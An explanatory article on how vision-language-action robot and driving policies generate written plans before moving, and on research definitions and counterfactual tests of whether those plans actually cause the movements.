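# Do Robots Act on Their Stated Plans? The Faithfulness of Reasoning in Robot Policies

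## How do a robot policy's words reach its motors?

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", to robot movements. Most VLAs begin as vision-language models trained on images and text from the web, and are then trained on robot data to control movement. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) credit RT-2, a 2023 Google system, with popularising this approach. The first VLAs generated movements directly, without writing any text first. Since 2024, some have written text before moving, such as the next subtask, a description of the scene or a reason for braking. This text is the policy's stated plan. The policy's reasoning trace is everything it generates before an action, including the stated plan.

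Developers want the text because breaking a job into steps may help the robot do it, and because a person can read the steps and perhaps correct them. The second use works only if the words influence the motors. How much they can do so depends partly on what the part of the network that outputs movements receives, and when.

VLAs learn mostly from demonstrations, recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, with camera images paired with motor commands. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the recorded movement, given the recorded images and instruction. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, usually in a simulator, and training makes the outputs that led to a reward more likely, such as a reward for finishing the task. Either way, most current VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements produced in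 one step, before the policy processes new camera images.

### One decision, start to finish

Yin and colleagues' policy, DeepThinkVLA, is a convenient example because its text is plain English and its steps are easy to separate. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the text from one of its decisions in a simulated tabletop task with the instruction "turn on the stove".

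A vision encoder first converts the camera image into tokens, the numerical units that the network also uses for pieces of words. The network takes these tokens together with the text of the instruction and generates its output one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. For the stove, it generated about fifty words. They give the positions of the stove, its knob and the robot arm, include a goal ("The immediate goal is to rotate the knob"), and end with the command to turn the knob.

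After the policy finishes its text, the program appends seventy empty slots to the sequence, which differ only in their position. They hold ten movements of seven numbers each, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. The network fills all seventy slots in a single pass, choosing one of 2,048 levels between −1 and 1 for each. Every slot can draw on the image tokens, the instruction, the finished text and all the other slots. The robot then carries out the ten movements, the camera supplies a new image, and the policy writes a new text without the old one as input. Trinh and colleagues stopped each attempt after 300 simulation steps, so one attempt contains at most thirty such texts.

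Filling the slots in parallel saves time. When Yin and colleagues trained a comparable policy to write its text and movements token by token, inference took four times as long as it did without text. With parallel slots, it took only 1.4 times as long as without text.

The policy learned to write from descriptions that other models added to the demonstrations afterwards. Yin and colleagues picked out the frames at which the gripper opened or closed, had a large vision-language model describe the scene and the next subtask for each, and trained a smaller model to annotate the frames in between. This produced 273,465 annotated frames for one simulated benchmark. The people who steered the robots wrote none of this text, and they had their own reasons for the movements it describes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to reproduce both the text and the movements. When the image and instruction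 are enough to predict a movement, this training puts little pressure on the network to use the text to predict it.

### What the action generator can read

The design goes back to Embodied Chain-of-Thought, which Zawalski, Chen, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They trained OpenVLA, an open-source policy, to write text before it outputs an action. The text gives the task, a plan, the current subtask, the next move, and the positions of the gripper and of the objects in the image. The same network generates the text and the action in one sequence, so it can use the image, the instruction and all of the text when it generates the action tokens. The absolute success rate rose by 28% on tasks that tested generalisation. However, the policy had to generate about 350 tokens per step, whereas OpenVLA alone needs seven.

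Much of the later work has been about how much reasoning slows a policy down. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) list slow inference and the need for specially annotated data among the core limitations of robot reasoning, and their lighter recipes ran three times faster. *MoTVLA*, a more recent design, starts from the same problem: policies are hard to steer with language unless they generate reasoning, which delays their responses.

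*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) saves time by generating text less often. At each step, the network first outputs a marker that begins either a stretch of text or an action chunk. It learns to choose text at a few junctures, such as the end of a subtask, an error, or an interruption by a person. The text describes the scene, the overall plan, the progress so far and the next step, and it stays in the input until new text replaces it. To produce an action chunk, the network receives the current images, the images from when the text was last updated, the instruction, the text and the robot's joint state. On a cooking task that ended with scooping scrambled egg onto a plate, the robot took about as long as one running a policy that generates no text.

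Many chunks share the same text, and only the current images and the joint state change from one chunk to the next. Differences between the chunks' movements must therefore come from those inputs or from random variation in the output. The text could at most account for what stays constant across the chunks, such as which ingredient the arm is reaching for.

π0.5, a household robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, has a narrower text and a stricter division of labour. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the network receives an overall command such as "put away the dishes" and predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate". A second step turns the subtask into an action chunk. Physical Intelligence likens the first step to chain-of-thought, the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The same network performs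 both, though the first runs less often than the second, and the second reads the subtask, the joint state and three of the robot's four cameras. It does not read the overall command. A request to put away the dishes can therefore reach the arms only by way of the subtask, which gives the text a job that no other input does in full (a sink full of plates may still suggest what to do with them). Outsiders have had trouble checking how the arrangement works in practice. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the documentation for a public version of the policy, subtask prediction was not part of what Physical Intelligence released.

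In driving, the movement is a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, arranges its data in a fixed order: images from several cameras, the car's recent motion, the reasoning, and the future trajectory. Each item is conditioned on all the items before it. The reasoning is meant to link something visible on the road to a concrete driving decision. A separate decoder then produces 64 waypoints, each a position and a heading, at ten per second, for a path of a little over six seconds. NVIDIA's engineers wanted the stated decision to condition or control the trajectory directly, and the design allows this. But because the trajectory is also conditioned on the images and the car's motion, it could still be determined entirely by what the cameras show.

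### The direct path

A short equation covers all of these designs. Write *o* for what the policy observes: the images, the instruction and, in some designs, the robot's joint state or recent motion. Write *z* for the text and *a* for the action chunk. The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the policy assigns, and the vertical bar means "given". Then

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

The last factor is the probability that the policy writes the text *z* given the observation *o*. The factor before it is the probability that the policy makes the movement *a* given both *z* and *o*. Their product is the probability of that text and movement together. Yin and colleagues write DeepThinkVLA in this form, with separate letters for the image and the instruction. Black and colleagues use a variant in which the overall command appears only in the factor for the text.

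On its own, the equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy that outputs a text and a movement, even one whose movements ignore the text. In that case, π(a | z, o) is the same whatever *z* contains, so it reduces to π(a | o), and the text is only a caption. At the opposite extreme, π(a | z, o) would reduce to π(a | z), and the observation would affect the movement only through the text.

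None of the designs above is at that second extreme, and a useful robot could hardly be. The action generator needs the image because "Turn the knob on the stove" does not contain the seventy numbers that bring a gripper from its current position to this particular knob. Zawalski and colleagues put more of the needed information into the text by having their policy write out the positions of the gripper and the objects, but the action tokens can still draw on the image. The *o* in π(a | z, o) supplies what the text leaves out, but it also creates a direct path, a route by which camera images influence the action without passing through the text. In DeepThinkVLA and OneTwoVLA, the instruction can also bypass the stated plan, since the action generator receives both.

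The direct path from image to action makes it easy for words and movements to match. Suppose the camera shows a single block beside a basket. The policy can write "pick up the block" from that image, and its action generator can produce a reach towards the block from the same image, without using the text. Deleting the sentence might not change the movement at all. An onlooker would see the robot do what it had announced, whether or not the text caused the reach. This is why the faithfulness of stated plans is in question. A plan is faithful, roughly, if the content of its text causes the movement in the way the text describes.

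### Where researchers test these policies

How much the text can affect a robot's actions depends on the task as well as on how the policy connects the two. The most common benchmark for robot arms is LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites of ten. Policies are scored on task success, the share of attempts in which the robot achieves the required end state. Yin and colleagues ran every task from 50 random starting arrangements. Trinh and colleagues examined the task definition files to determine what language has to contribute in each suite.

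| LIBERO suite | Scenes | Goals | What language must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | ten different goals | the goal itself |
| Spatial | 1 | always a bowl onto a plate | which of two identical bowls |
| Object | 10 | always an object into a basket | which object |
| Long | 9 | ten different goals, mostly compound | little, since the scene fixes the task |

A policy could do well on LIBERO-Long by recognising the scene and replaying the movements that go with it, so if altering its reasoning text changed nothing there, we would learn little about whether it relies on that text elsewhere. LIBERO-Goal is a better test because the same tabletop is used for ten different goals, and the image doesn't show which one is wanted. Trinh and colleagues chose it for their main text-rewriting experiment for that reason. But the instruction also names the goal, and in DeepThinkVLA the instruction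 reaches the action slots directly, so an experimenter has to separate its effect from that of the reasoning text.

Success on LIBERO is also close to its ceiling. DeepThinkVLA averages 97.0%, which leaves little room for differences in the quality of the text to show. LIBERO-Plus makes the tasks harder by varying the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of objects. Some policies are brittle under these changes. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeds in 94.2% of attempts on LIBERO in the figures that Yin and colleagues compiled, but in 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 13.8% when the camera moves. DeepThinkVLA scores 79.0% on LIBERO-Plus. But Yin and colleagues point out that most of these variations leave the correct subgoal the same; for example, the bowl still has to go on the plate when the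 lights dim. A good score on LIBERO-Plus is therefore mainly evidence of robust perception, and only weak evidence about whether the stated plan governs the arm.

Driving research draws a further distinction, between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test the policy receives recordings of real driving and predicts a trajectory, and the researcher compares the prediction with what the human driver did. The usual score is average displacement error:

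ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Here pₜ is the car's recorded position at waypoint *t*, p̂ₜ is the predicted position, the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them, and the sum runs over all *T* waypoints. Lower values are better, but they measure similarity to one driver's trajectory and are only a rough guide to safety. For example, on a straight road with 64 waypoints at ten per second, a plan that keeps to the driver's line but travels a steady two metres per second slower ends 12.8 metres behind and has an average displacement error of 6.5 metres. That plan may be just as safe as the driver's, yet it can score far worse than a plan that clips a cyclist.

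In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it observes next. When a policy steers a car, for example, small errors can build up, and researchers can count collisions and departures from the road. CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic, is a standard setting for these driving tests in academic work. Robot-arm trials in LIBERO are also closed-loop, because each chunk of actions changes the scene from which the policy generates its next text. Editing a sentence in that text can therefore have effects that an open-loop score doesn't measure. The edit's effect can also be undone a moment later, when the policy generates different text from a new observation.

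None of these scores measures anything about the text. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories, and 35% fewer departures from the road in closed-loop simulation. Those are good reasons to train a car on reasoning, but a car could drive better because it learned to write explanations and still not act on the one it has just written.

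## What would make a robot's stated plan faithful?

A robot's stated plan is faithful if it causes the robot's action. Suppose someone asks a robot to bring whichever is nearer, a cup or a bowl. The robot's policy writes "The cup is nearer, so pick up the cup", and the arm moves towards the cup. The plan is faithful only if that sentence sent the arm to the cup. It isn't enough for the sentence to convince a bystander, match what the arm does, or help the policy choose the right object. Causation is also harder to measure than any of these.

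### Plausible, functional, in agreement, faithful

Researchers studying language models encountered this problem first. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind a model's output. They criticized many authors for conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the program reached its prediction may be the worst outcome.

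In their view, asking people to rate explanations cannot show whether the explanations are faithful, because a person who already understood the model would not need them. Someone who reads "The cup is nearer, so pick up the cup" can look at the table and find the plan sensible, but cannot tell from this whether the arm acted on that reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

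Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better because the highlights would indicate which answers were right, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Similarly, a robot whose text turned to gibberish before every failure would be useful to a supervisor, even if the text didn't reflect how the robot chose its actions.

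Developers add reasoning text to robot policies partly to improve performance, which is a separate goal from faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the policy's decisions and faithful if it reflects the process that produces them. Reasoning can be functional but unfaithful. For instance, training a network to describe scenes might improve its internal representation of where things are, and the action generator could use that representation but ignore the words.

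Foutter and colleagues looked for a link between the quality of the text and the quality of the predicted path in NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. An annotator compared texts from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, judging whether they differed in substance and whether they fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the predicted path closer to the human driver's even where the text had stayed the same or become worse. The study did not measure whether the text influenced the path, so the path might still have depended on the text in either version of the model.

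Agreement means that the movement matches the stated plan, whatever caused it. According to Foutter and colleagues, agreement is the usual measure when developers consider faithfulness at all. This may be because anyone with a recording of the text and the movement can check it. A policy can have plausible, functional text that agrees with its movements and still be unfaithful, if its action generator uses only the camera input and ignores the text. A policy that reliably carries out its own bad plans is faithful, even though its reasoning makes it perform worse.

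### Reporting a cause and being one

The word "reflects" suits an explanation given after a decision. A robot's stated plan comes before the movement and is one of its inputs, so it can both reflect the process that produces the movement and be part of it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a car that writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". They call this a double promise: the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Either half can hold without the other. Suppose the image of the pedestrian makes the car brake through the direct path from image to action, while the same network writes the sentence. The sentence correctly reports that the pedestrian caused the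 braking, but it did not contribute to the braking.

A true report may be enough for a passenger who only wants to know why the car slowed, but it doesn't help a supervisor who hopes to change the car's behaviour by correcting the text. The report could also easily stop matching the movement, since the two are linked only because both respond to the same features of the scene. These are reasons to prefer the stronger, causal definition, in which a stated plan is faithful to the degree that its content causes the movement in the way the text describes.

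The words "to the degree" also follow Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is shorter than the process it explains and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for graded measures, which might vary by model, task, or region of the input. They also warned against trusting a design because it looks transparent, a warning that applies to any policy that writes its plan before it moves.

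### From the camera to the path, one step at a time

Foutter and colleagues give the causal idea a precise form. Their driving policy writes text in three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for a move (z₂), and a short command such as "yield" or "turn right" (z₃). As in the designs described earlier, every step can draw on the observation *o* and on all the text before it, and so can the path *a*. They then describe what an ideally faithful policy would look like:

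π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The observation appears only in the first factor. Each later step depends only on the step just before it, so that step must contain all the information the later one needs. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane, the policy describes the tree, the clear lane beside it and the dashed line between the lanes. It then derives a reason to change lanes from the description, a command from the reason, and a path from the command alone.

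This equation describes probabilities, and probabilities alone can't show what causes what. When a policy itself writes "turn right", the camera usually shows a road on which turning right makes sense, so the path may turn right because of the image. Foutter and colleagues therefore add a condition about interventions. The notation do(zₖ = zₖ′), borrowed from the theory of causal inference, means that someone overwrites step *k* with new text zₖ′ instead of waiting for the policy to write it. For a policy they call mechanistically faithful,

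p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The left side gives the probabilities of the paths after the overwriting, with the observation and the earlier text unchanged. On the right, E is an average over the later steps that the policy would write from the new one. When someone overwrites the command itself, no later steps remain, so the right side is just p(a | z₃′), which includes neither the observation nor the earlier text. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, even if the camera image originally suggested keeping the lane.

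Because this account uses an average, the policy must rewrite its later steps after an edit. If an experimenter changes the scene description but keeps the old command fixed, an ideally faithful policy should produce the old path, because the path depends only on the command. An unchanged path in that case is not evidence that the policy is unfaithful.

### Five consistency checks, and what they leave out

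Overwriting text throughout training is generally impractical, in Foutter and colleagues' judgement, so they looked for signs of faithfulness in ordinary output. They chose five pairs of items that ought to fit together. For the fallen tree, failures might look like this:

| Pair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| observation and scene description | The description mentions only an empty road. |
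| scene description and justification | The description mentions the tree, but the justification is a red light. |
| justification and command | The justification supports changing lanes, but the command is "keep lane". |
| command and path | The command is "change lanes", but the path runs straight into the tree. |
| justification and path | The justification is to give the tree plenty of room; the path changes lanes but clips the branches. |

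The last pair skips a step. It is there because a path can satisfy a terse command while failing to carry out the reason given for it. Write R(u, v) = 1 if a pair fits together and 0 if it doesn't. The consistency of the whole trace is the product

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

so a single failure makes F zero. Foutter and colleagues argue that if a policy is mechanistically faithful, and if the judge of the five pairs never errs, then F always equals 1. Their proof takes neighbouring pairs first. Each step comes from its predecessor alone and realises the meaning of that predecessor, so the pair fits. For the pair that skips a step, whatever the path contains must have come through the command, so it is traceable to the justification as well. All five values are 1, and so is their product.

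Passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a policy can write a flawless sequence of description, justification and command while computing the path from the camera input without relying on that text. Foutter and colleagues say this explicitly, though they still train a critic to score the pairs and use its scores as a reward.

Even the claim that a faithful plan must pass the check between command and path depends on more than the two equations, because the proof also assumes that each step carries out the meaning of the one before. Suppose a policy's path depends on the command alone, but "turn left" always produces a right turn and "turn right" a left turn. The policy satisfies the equation for the ideal chain, and overwriting the command changes the path every time, with no interference from the camera. Yet it fails the check on every turn. The equations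 fix the route by which influence travels, but a faithful plan also needs that influence to follow the ordinary meaning of the words. An edit to the text has a semantic effect when it changes the movement in the direction that the new meaning calls for.

### Two policies with the same record

The invented numbers below show how little ordinary running reveals. We say the camera "favours" whichever object is nearer. In ordinary running, both policies always name that object in their plans. The table gives the probability that the arm reaches for the cup; otherwise, it reaches for the bowl.

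| Camera favours | Plan names | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | cup | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| cup | bowl | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| bowl | cup | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| bowl | bowl | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the cases in the first and last rows occur in ordinary operation, and the policies behave identically in those cases. The arm reaches 95% of the time for the object named in the plan, so even a year of recordings of ordinary operation would not distinguish the policies.

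The middle rows need an intervention. In policy A, changing the plan from "cup" to "bowl" lowers the probability of reaching for the cup by 15 percentage points, from 0.95 to 0.80 when the cup is nearer and from 0.20 to 0.05 when the bowl is nearer. Swapping the positions of the two objects, so that the camera image favours the other one, shifts the probability by 75 points if the plan stays the same (from 0.95 to 0.20, or from 0.80 to 0.05). In policy B, editing the plan shifts the probability by 75 points and swapping the objects shifts it by 15. If the plan alone determined the choice, with the same 5% rate of slips, editing it would shift the probability by 90 points and swapping the objects would have no effect. Policy A's plan therefore has a sixth of the influence it could have, and policy B's has five-sixths.

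*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three requirements for the written reasoning of language models. Sufficiency means that the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer. Completeness means that, given the text, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer. Necessity means that changing the text changes the answer. In normal operation, policy A does well on the first two. Its plan leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the choice (a coin toss has 1 bit), and the image adds no further information because the plan always names the object that the image favours. Policy A is weak only on necessity, which, as Jia and colleagues point out, no one can determine from a transcript.

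*Breaking the Chain* (2026) likewise distinguishes how often a model's decisions fit its own intermediate output from how often they still fit after someone has altered that output. It treats a gap between the two rates as the sign of unfaithful reasoning. For policy A, agreement drops from 95% to 20% when the plan conflicts with what the camera shows.

Manalu and colleagues found something like policy A in a real driving policy, AutoVLA. Its stated decision was to go left or right in 202 scenes, and its path ended on the stated side in 187 of them. But when they changed the stated decision in three different ways in the same dataset, the path moved on average only 0.01 to 0.20 metres more than it did after a harmless paraphrase. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.37 metres. This comparison is rougher than the one with the cup and the bowl, because blanking the cameras is a far more drastic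 change than adding one false sentence. Still, it shows that the path can usually match the text even when changing the text has little effect on the path. Changing the stated decision had larger effects in Alpamayo-1.5, yet its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, so text can also influence a car's path without reliably predicting it.

Measures of faithfulness built on different assumptions can rank the same policies differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models, where researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies and reach conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

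### Which decisions can the text be required to settle?

In Foutter and colleagues' ideal chain, the movement depends only on the last step of text. No useful robot could meet this condition literally because, as with the stove knob, a short command leaves out the numbers that the movement requires. The condition is demanding even for systems that handle only text. *CASE* (2026) defines a language model's answer as faithful when it depends only on the written reasoning, and acknowledges that this is difficult to achieve in natural language.

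The strict condition is fair when the intermediate step fully determines the answer. In one task from *Breaking the Chain*, a model fills in a true-or-false marking scheme for a chemistry answer and then gives a score. Each entry has a known weight, so if one entry is flipped, there is exactly one correct new score. A robot's plan, however, determines only some features of the movement.

So it makes sense to split the movement. Let *d* be the decision within the movement that the text addresses, such as whether the arm goes for the cup or the bowl. Because *d* is a feature of the movement *a*, the probability divides into two factors:

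π(a | z, o) = π(d | z, o) · π(a | d, z, o)

The first factor is the probability of the decision, and the second is the probability of the exact movement given that decision. A workable condition for faithfulness restricts only the first factor. Once the text is written, the observation should not affect *d*, so that π(d | z, o) = π(d | z). The second factor can depend on the camera to any degree. Policy B comes fairly close to meeting this condition and policy A does not, though both need the camera to find the handle.

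What belongs in *d* depends on what the text states. "Pick up the cup" specifies an object and a kind of action, so it can be required to determine those, but not the grip, the speed or the path of the elbow. The texts in Embodied Chain-of-Thought include the positions of the gripper and the objects, so they could be required to determine more of the movement. Nearly any movement is consistent with "Proceed carefully", and hardly any edit to it would require a different movement. A faithfulness score therefore means little without some indication of how specific the text was. The plan must also be possible in the scene. If there is no bowl on the table, a robot's failure to pick one up is not evidence for or against faithfulness.

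The condition just given is harder to apply in emergencies. Suppose the plan is "pick up the cup" and a child's hand closes around the cup while the arm is reaching for it. Under the condition, seeing the hand should not affect whether the arm goes for the cup, but anyone in the room would want it to. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tradeoff in driving. Coupling the car's actions tightly to its text makes the text a reliable account of its behaviour but lets mistakes in the text affect the driving. Looser coupling protects the car from those mistakes but makes its explanations unreliable.

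One answer is that the policy should stop and write a new plan, so that the new movement would be faithful to it. But writing takes time, and some policies keep the same text for many action chunks. A reflex that bypasses the text may be good engineering. In that case, it is accurate to say that the plan determines which object the arm goes for but not when the arm stops. This is the kind of graded verdict that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

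### When the robot drops the cup

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, define faithfulness by what happens in the world. Their "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" is the mismatch between a policy's textual plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Formally, they want a policy to maximise

E[R(future observations, plan)]

where R measures whether what the robot later observes satisfies the subgoal in the plan, and the average runs over both the policy's random choices and the behaviour of the physical world. Their example is a robot that plans to pick up a tin of soup and grasps the cream cheese. On the ten household tasks used in training, the plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the movements.

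The outcome matters to a person waiting for soup, but this definition is too broad to describe how a robot's words relate to its movements. A gripper that closes a centimetre short of the tin fails to realise the plan, and so does one that reaches for the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues include both failures, describing actions that are imprecise at best and pursue a different subgoal at worst. Yet the first robot's plan may have determined its movement as fully as any plan could. We could test this by changing "soup" to "butter" in the plan and checking whether the gripper now closes a centimetre short of the butter. Because the average also depends on the physical world, greasing the tin would make the same network with the same plans count as less faithful.

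The choice of the wrong object is also ambiguous. The action generator may have ignored the word "soup", which would be a failure of faithfulness, or it may have used the word but mistaken the cream cheese for soup, which would be a failure of recognition. The two failures need different fixes.

The definition is also too generous. A policy whose text only captions its movements, without influencing them, would earn a perfect score as long as the caption was right and the robot moved accurately. In effect, Wu and colleagues measure whether the outcome matches the plan. That is worth measuring and improving, but a high score would not show that editing the plan changes what the robot does.

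### False plans and meaningless ones

A plan can be wrong and still be faithful. Trinh and colleagues left the instruction "turn on the stove" unchanged but replaced "stove" with "cream cheese box" throughout the text that DeepThinkVLA had generated. In one such attempt, the robot lifted the cream cheese box. The altered text was wrong for the task, but it caused the movement, which is much of what a faithful plan should do, and it overrode a correct instruction. They inspected only five recordings of this kind, all of one task. The robot still turned on the stove in three and went for the cream cheese box in the other two.

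Even there, the robot's action only partly matched the text. The original text ended with a command to turn the knob on the stove, so the altered version told the robot to turn a knob on a cream cheese box. The box has no knob, and the robot picked up the box instead. The meaning of the object's name affected what the robot did, but the meaning of the verb apparently did not, or could not in that scene.

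A faithful policy can also fail the five consistency checks if its description is false. Suppose a driving policy overlooks the fallen tree, writes that the road is empty, and drives on because of what it wrote. The text governed every step of the movement, but the check between observation and description fails, so F is zero. Here too, a faithful policy is certain to pass only if we also assume that it describes the scene correctly. A supervisor would want to know separately whether the text is true and whether it governs the movement.

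At the other extreme, text can affect the movement without its meaning playing any part. Nguyen and colleagues studied ORION, a driving policy that writes a scene description, a list of important objects and a driving decision. They took text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average over the drive. When they shuffled the words at random, leaving no plan to follow, the distance still fell in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres on average. When they replaced the text with the single word "depicts", repeated, it fell in 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 metres on average.

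Changing ORION's text can change its path, so ORION would pass a test of necessity that checked only for such a change. But the influence comes from token patterns, apparently learned in training, and the plan that a person reads in the text has no discernible role. Nguyen and colleagues also measured agreement, by checking whether the text's intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down was compatible with the car's commanded speed. ORION's speed was compatible with its text over 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard, and they judged its agreement the best of the three policies they tested. They attribute this agreement to the text and the path responding independently to the same image.

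## How do robots' stated plans and movements come apart?

Robots often fail to follow their stated plans, even when nobody has edited the text. The arm may be too clumsy to carry out the plan, or the text may be out of date by the time the motors move. The scene may be unlike anything in training, or the policy may have determined the movement without using the text. These cases look much the same to an observer, but only the last is clearly a failure of faithfulness.

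### Weak motor skill

The robot that planned to take the soup but grasped the cream cheese ran on a policy that Wu and colleagues built from π0 with the OneTwoVLA recipe. The recipe makes the policy alternate between text and movement. Each text lists the steps of the task, the steps already done and the step to do now. The policy's plans for familiar tasks were always correct, and most of its failures came from the movements.

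Wu and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to pretraining. A model that has already learned from images and text on the web needs few robot examples to write a sensible plan, but that earlier training didn't teach it to move a gripper. The robot training objective also scores the text and the movement separately, without measuring whether the movement achieves the plan. As the training set grew, the policy planned better for new combinations of familiar tasks, but Wu and colleagues suspect that its movements also became more varied and so more likely to depart from a correct plan. Still, when they sampled several movements for the same text, they could often find one that achieved the plan, and they based their remedy on this.

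All of this happened in simulation, but physical arms have similar trouble. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compares four policies on a real arm and separates semantic failures, such as misunderstanding the scene, from execution failures. π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures, but all four policies had fairly high rates of execution failures. π0.5 also had the highest recovery rate, recovering from 30.77% of its failures, while SmolVLA had the lowest, at 3.23%. The study judged the robots against the task rather than a written plan, so its results show that motor skill is a bottleneck but not how often text and movement disagree.

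A simple ratio can help separate clumsiness from a wrong choice. *Mind to Hand* (2025), which introduces the Lumo-1 policy for the two-armed Astribot S1, reports how often the robot approaches the right object and place, and how often it completes the job. Dividing the second rate by the first gives roughly the share of right choices that the robot carries out successfully. In unfamiliar rooms, this share rose from 86.98% to 92.95% after training on data from several kinds of robot. The versions compared wrote no reasoning, but the same ratio would be informative for policies that do.

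Better reasoning alone doesn't give a robot the movement skills it lacks. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a simulated benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and completed between 76.7% and 90.0% of its attempts at three timed tasks. It completed none of its attempts at five tasks that require continuous contact or a carried load, including folding cloth and tracing with a pen. X-VLA, a policy trained on demonstrations, completed 192 cloth-folding attempts. We should therefore expect good plans but poor movements from many current systems, even if the plan fully determines the intended movement.

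### Late and stale plans

Writing out a plan also takes time, and the scene can change before the robot acts. At the hardest level of one task in *Mind2Act World*, the robot has 2.6 seconds to press a lit button, but GPT-6 Astra took 9.2 seconds on average to answer a request. It could still meet the deadline because the simulation pauses while the model computes. A physical robot would have no such pause and might reach for the button after its light had gone out. *In-Context VLA* (2026) argues that generating hundreds of tokens before each decision disrupts the timing that manipulation needs, and that errors in a long text carry over into the action. It gives these problems as reasons for a different design but doesn't measure how often they occur.

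A policy can act sooner if it uses text from an earlier step. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that on average only 8.4% of the high-level plan changed from one step to the next across 1,110 recorded episodes with Embodied Chain-of-Thought annotations. The lower-level parts changed more. Their parallel version generates the action and every part of the text at the same time, each from the previous step's text. An asynchronous version outputs an action at once and updates the text in the background. On LIBERO, the time per step fell from 5.0 seconds for the original method to 2.2 seconds for the parallel version and 0.7 for the asynchronous one.

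Outdated text should do the most harm when it contains the positions of objects that have since moved. The asynchronous version succeeded in 75% of attempts on LIBERO-Object, compared with 83% for the parallel version, and Duan and colleagues suggest that the lag between text and action may be responsible. But with 100 attempts per suite, the difference could easily be chance. On a physical Franka arm, the asynchronous version did better, at 70.0% against 63.3%, perhaps because quick reactions made up for the outdated text.

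Duan and colleagues also made the policies act before they had finished writing, and measured how far each early action was from the action taken after the complete text. The distance was generally smaller for the asynchronous version. They interpret this as lower faithfulness, and again suspect that the lag is the cause. If they are right, stale text can make a robot's movements depend less on what it writes, even where the robot succeeds more often.

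A plan can also change too easily. According to *Mind to Hand*, policies that predict a subtask before each movement, as π0.5 does, often produce inconsistent subtasks on real robots. A half-open microwave door looks much the same whether the robot is opening or closing it, so a policy that writes its plan from the current image alone may switch from opening the door to closing it. The arm would then appear to contradict its plan, although it was still carrying out the previous one.

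### Unfamiliar scenes

Small changes to a robot's surroundings can make its movements fail even when the correct plan stays the same. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a physical xArm7 running a version of π0.5 that had scored 95.0% on picking up and placing objects in the workspace where it was fine-tuned. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the policy succeeded in nine or ten out of ten attempts when the object fell within the range covered by the training data, and in at most two when it fell outside that range. Every failure was a missed grasp, and the same error recurred within each run of ten. The policy was following an instruction, not a plan of its own, but a written plan to pick up the object would have been correct throughout.

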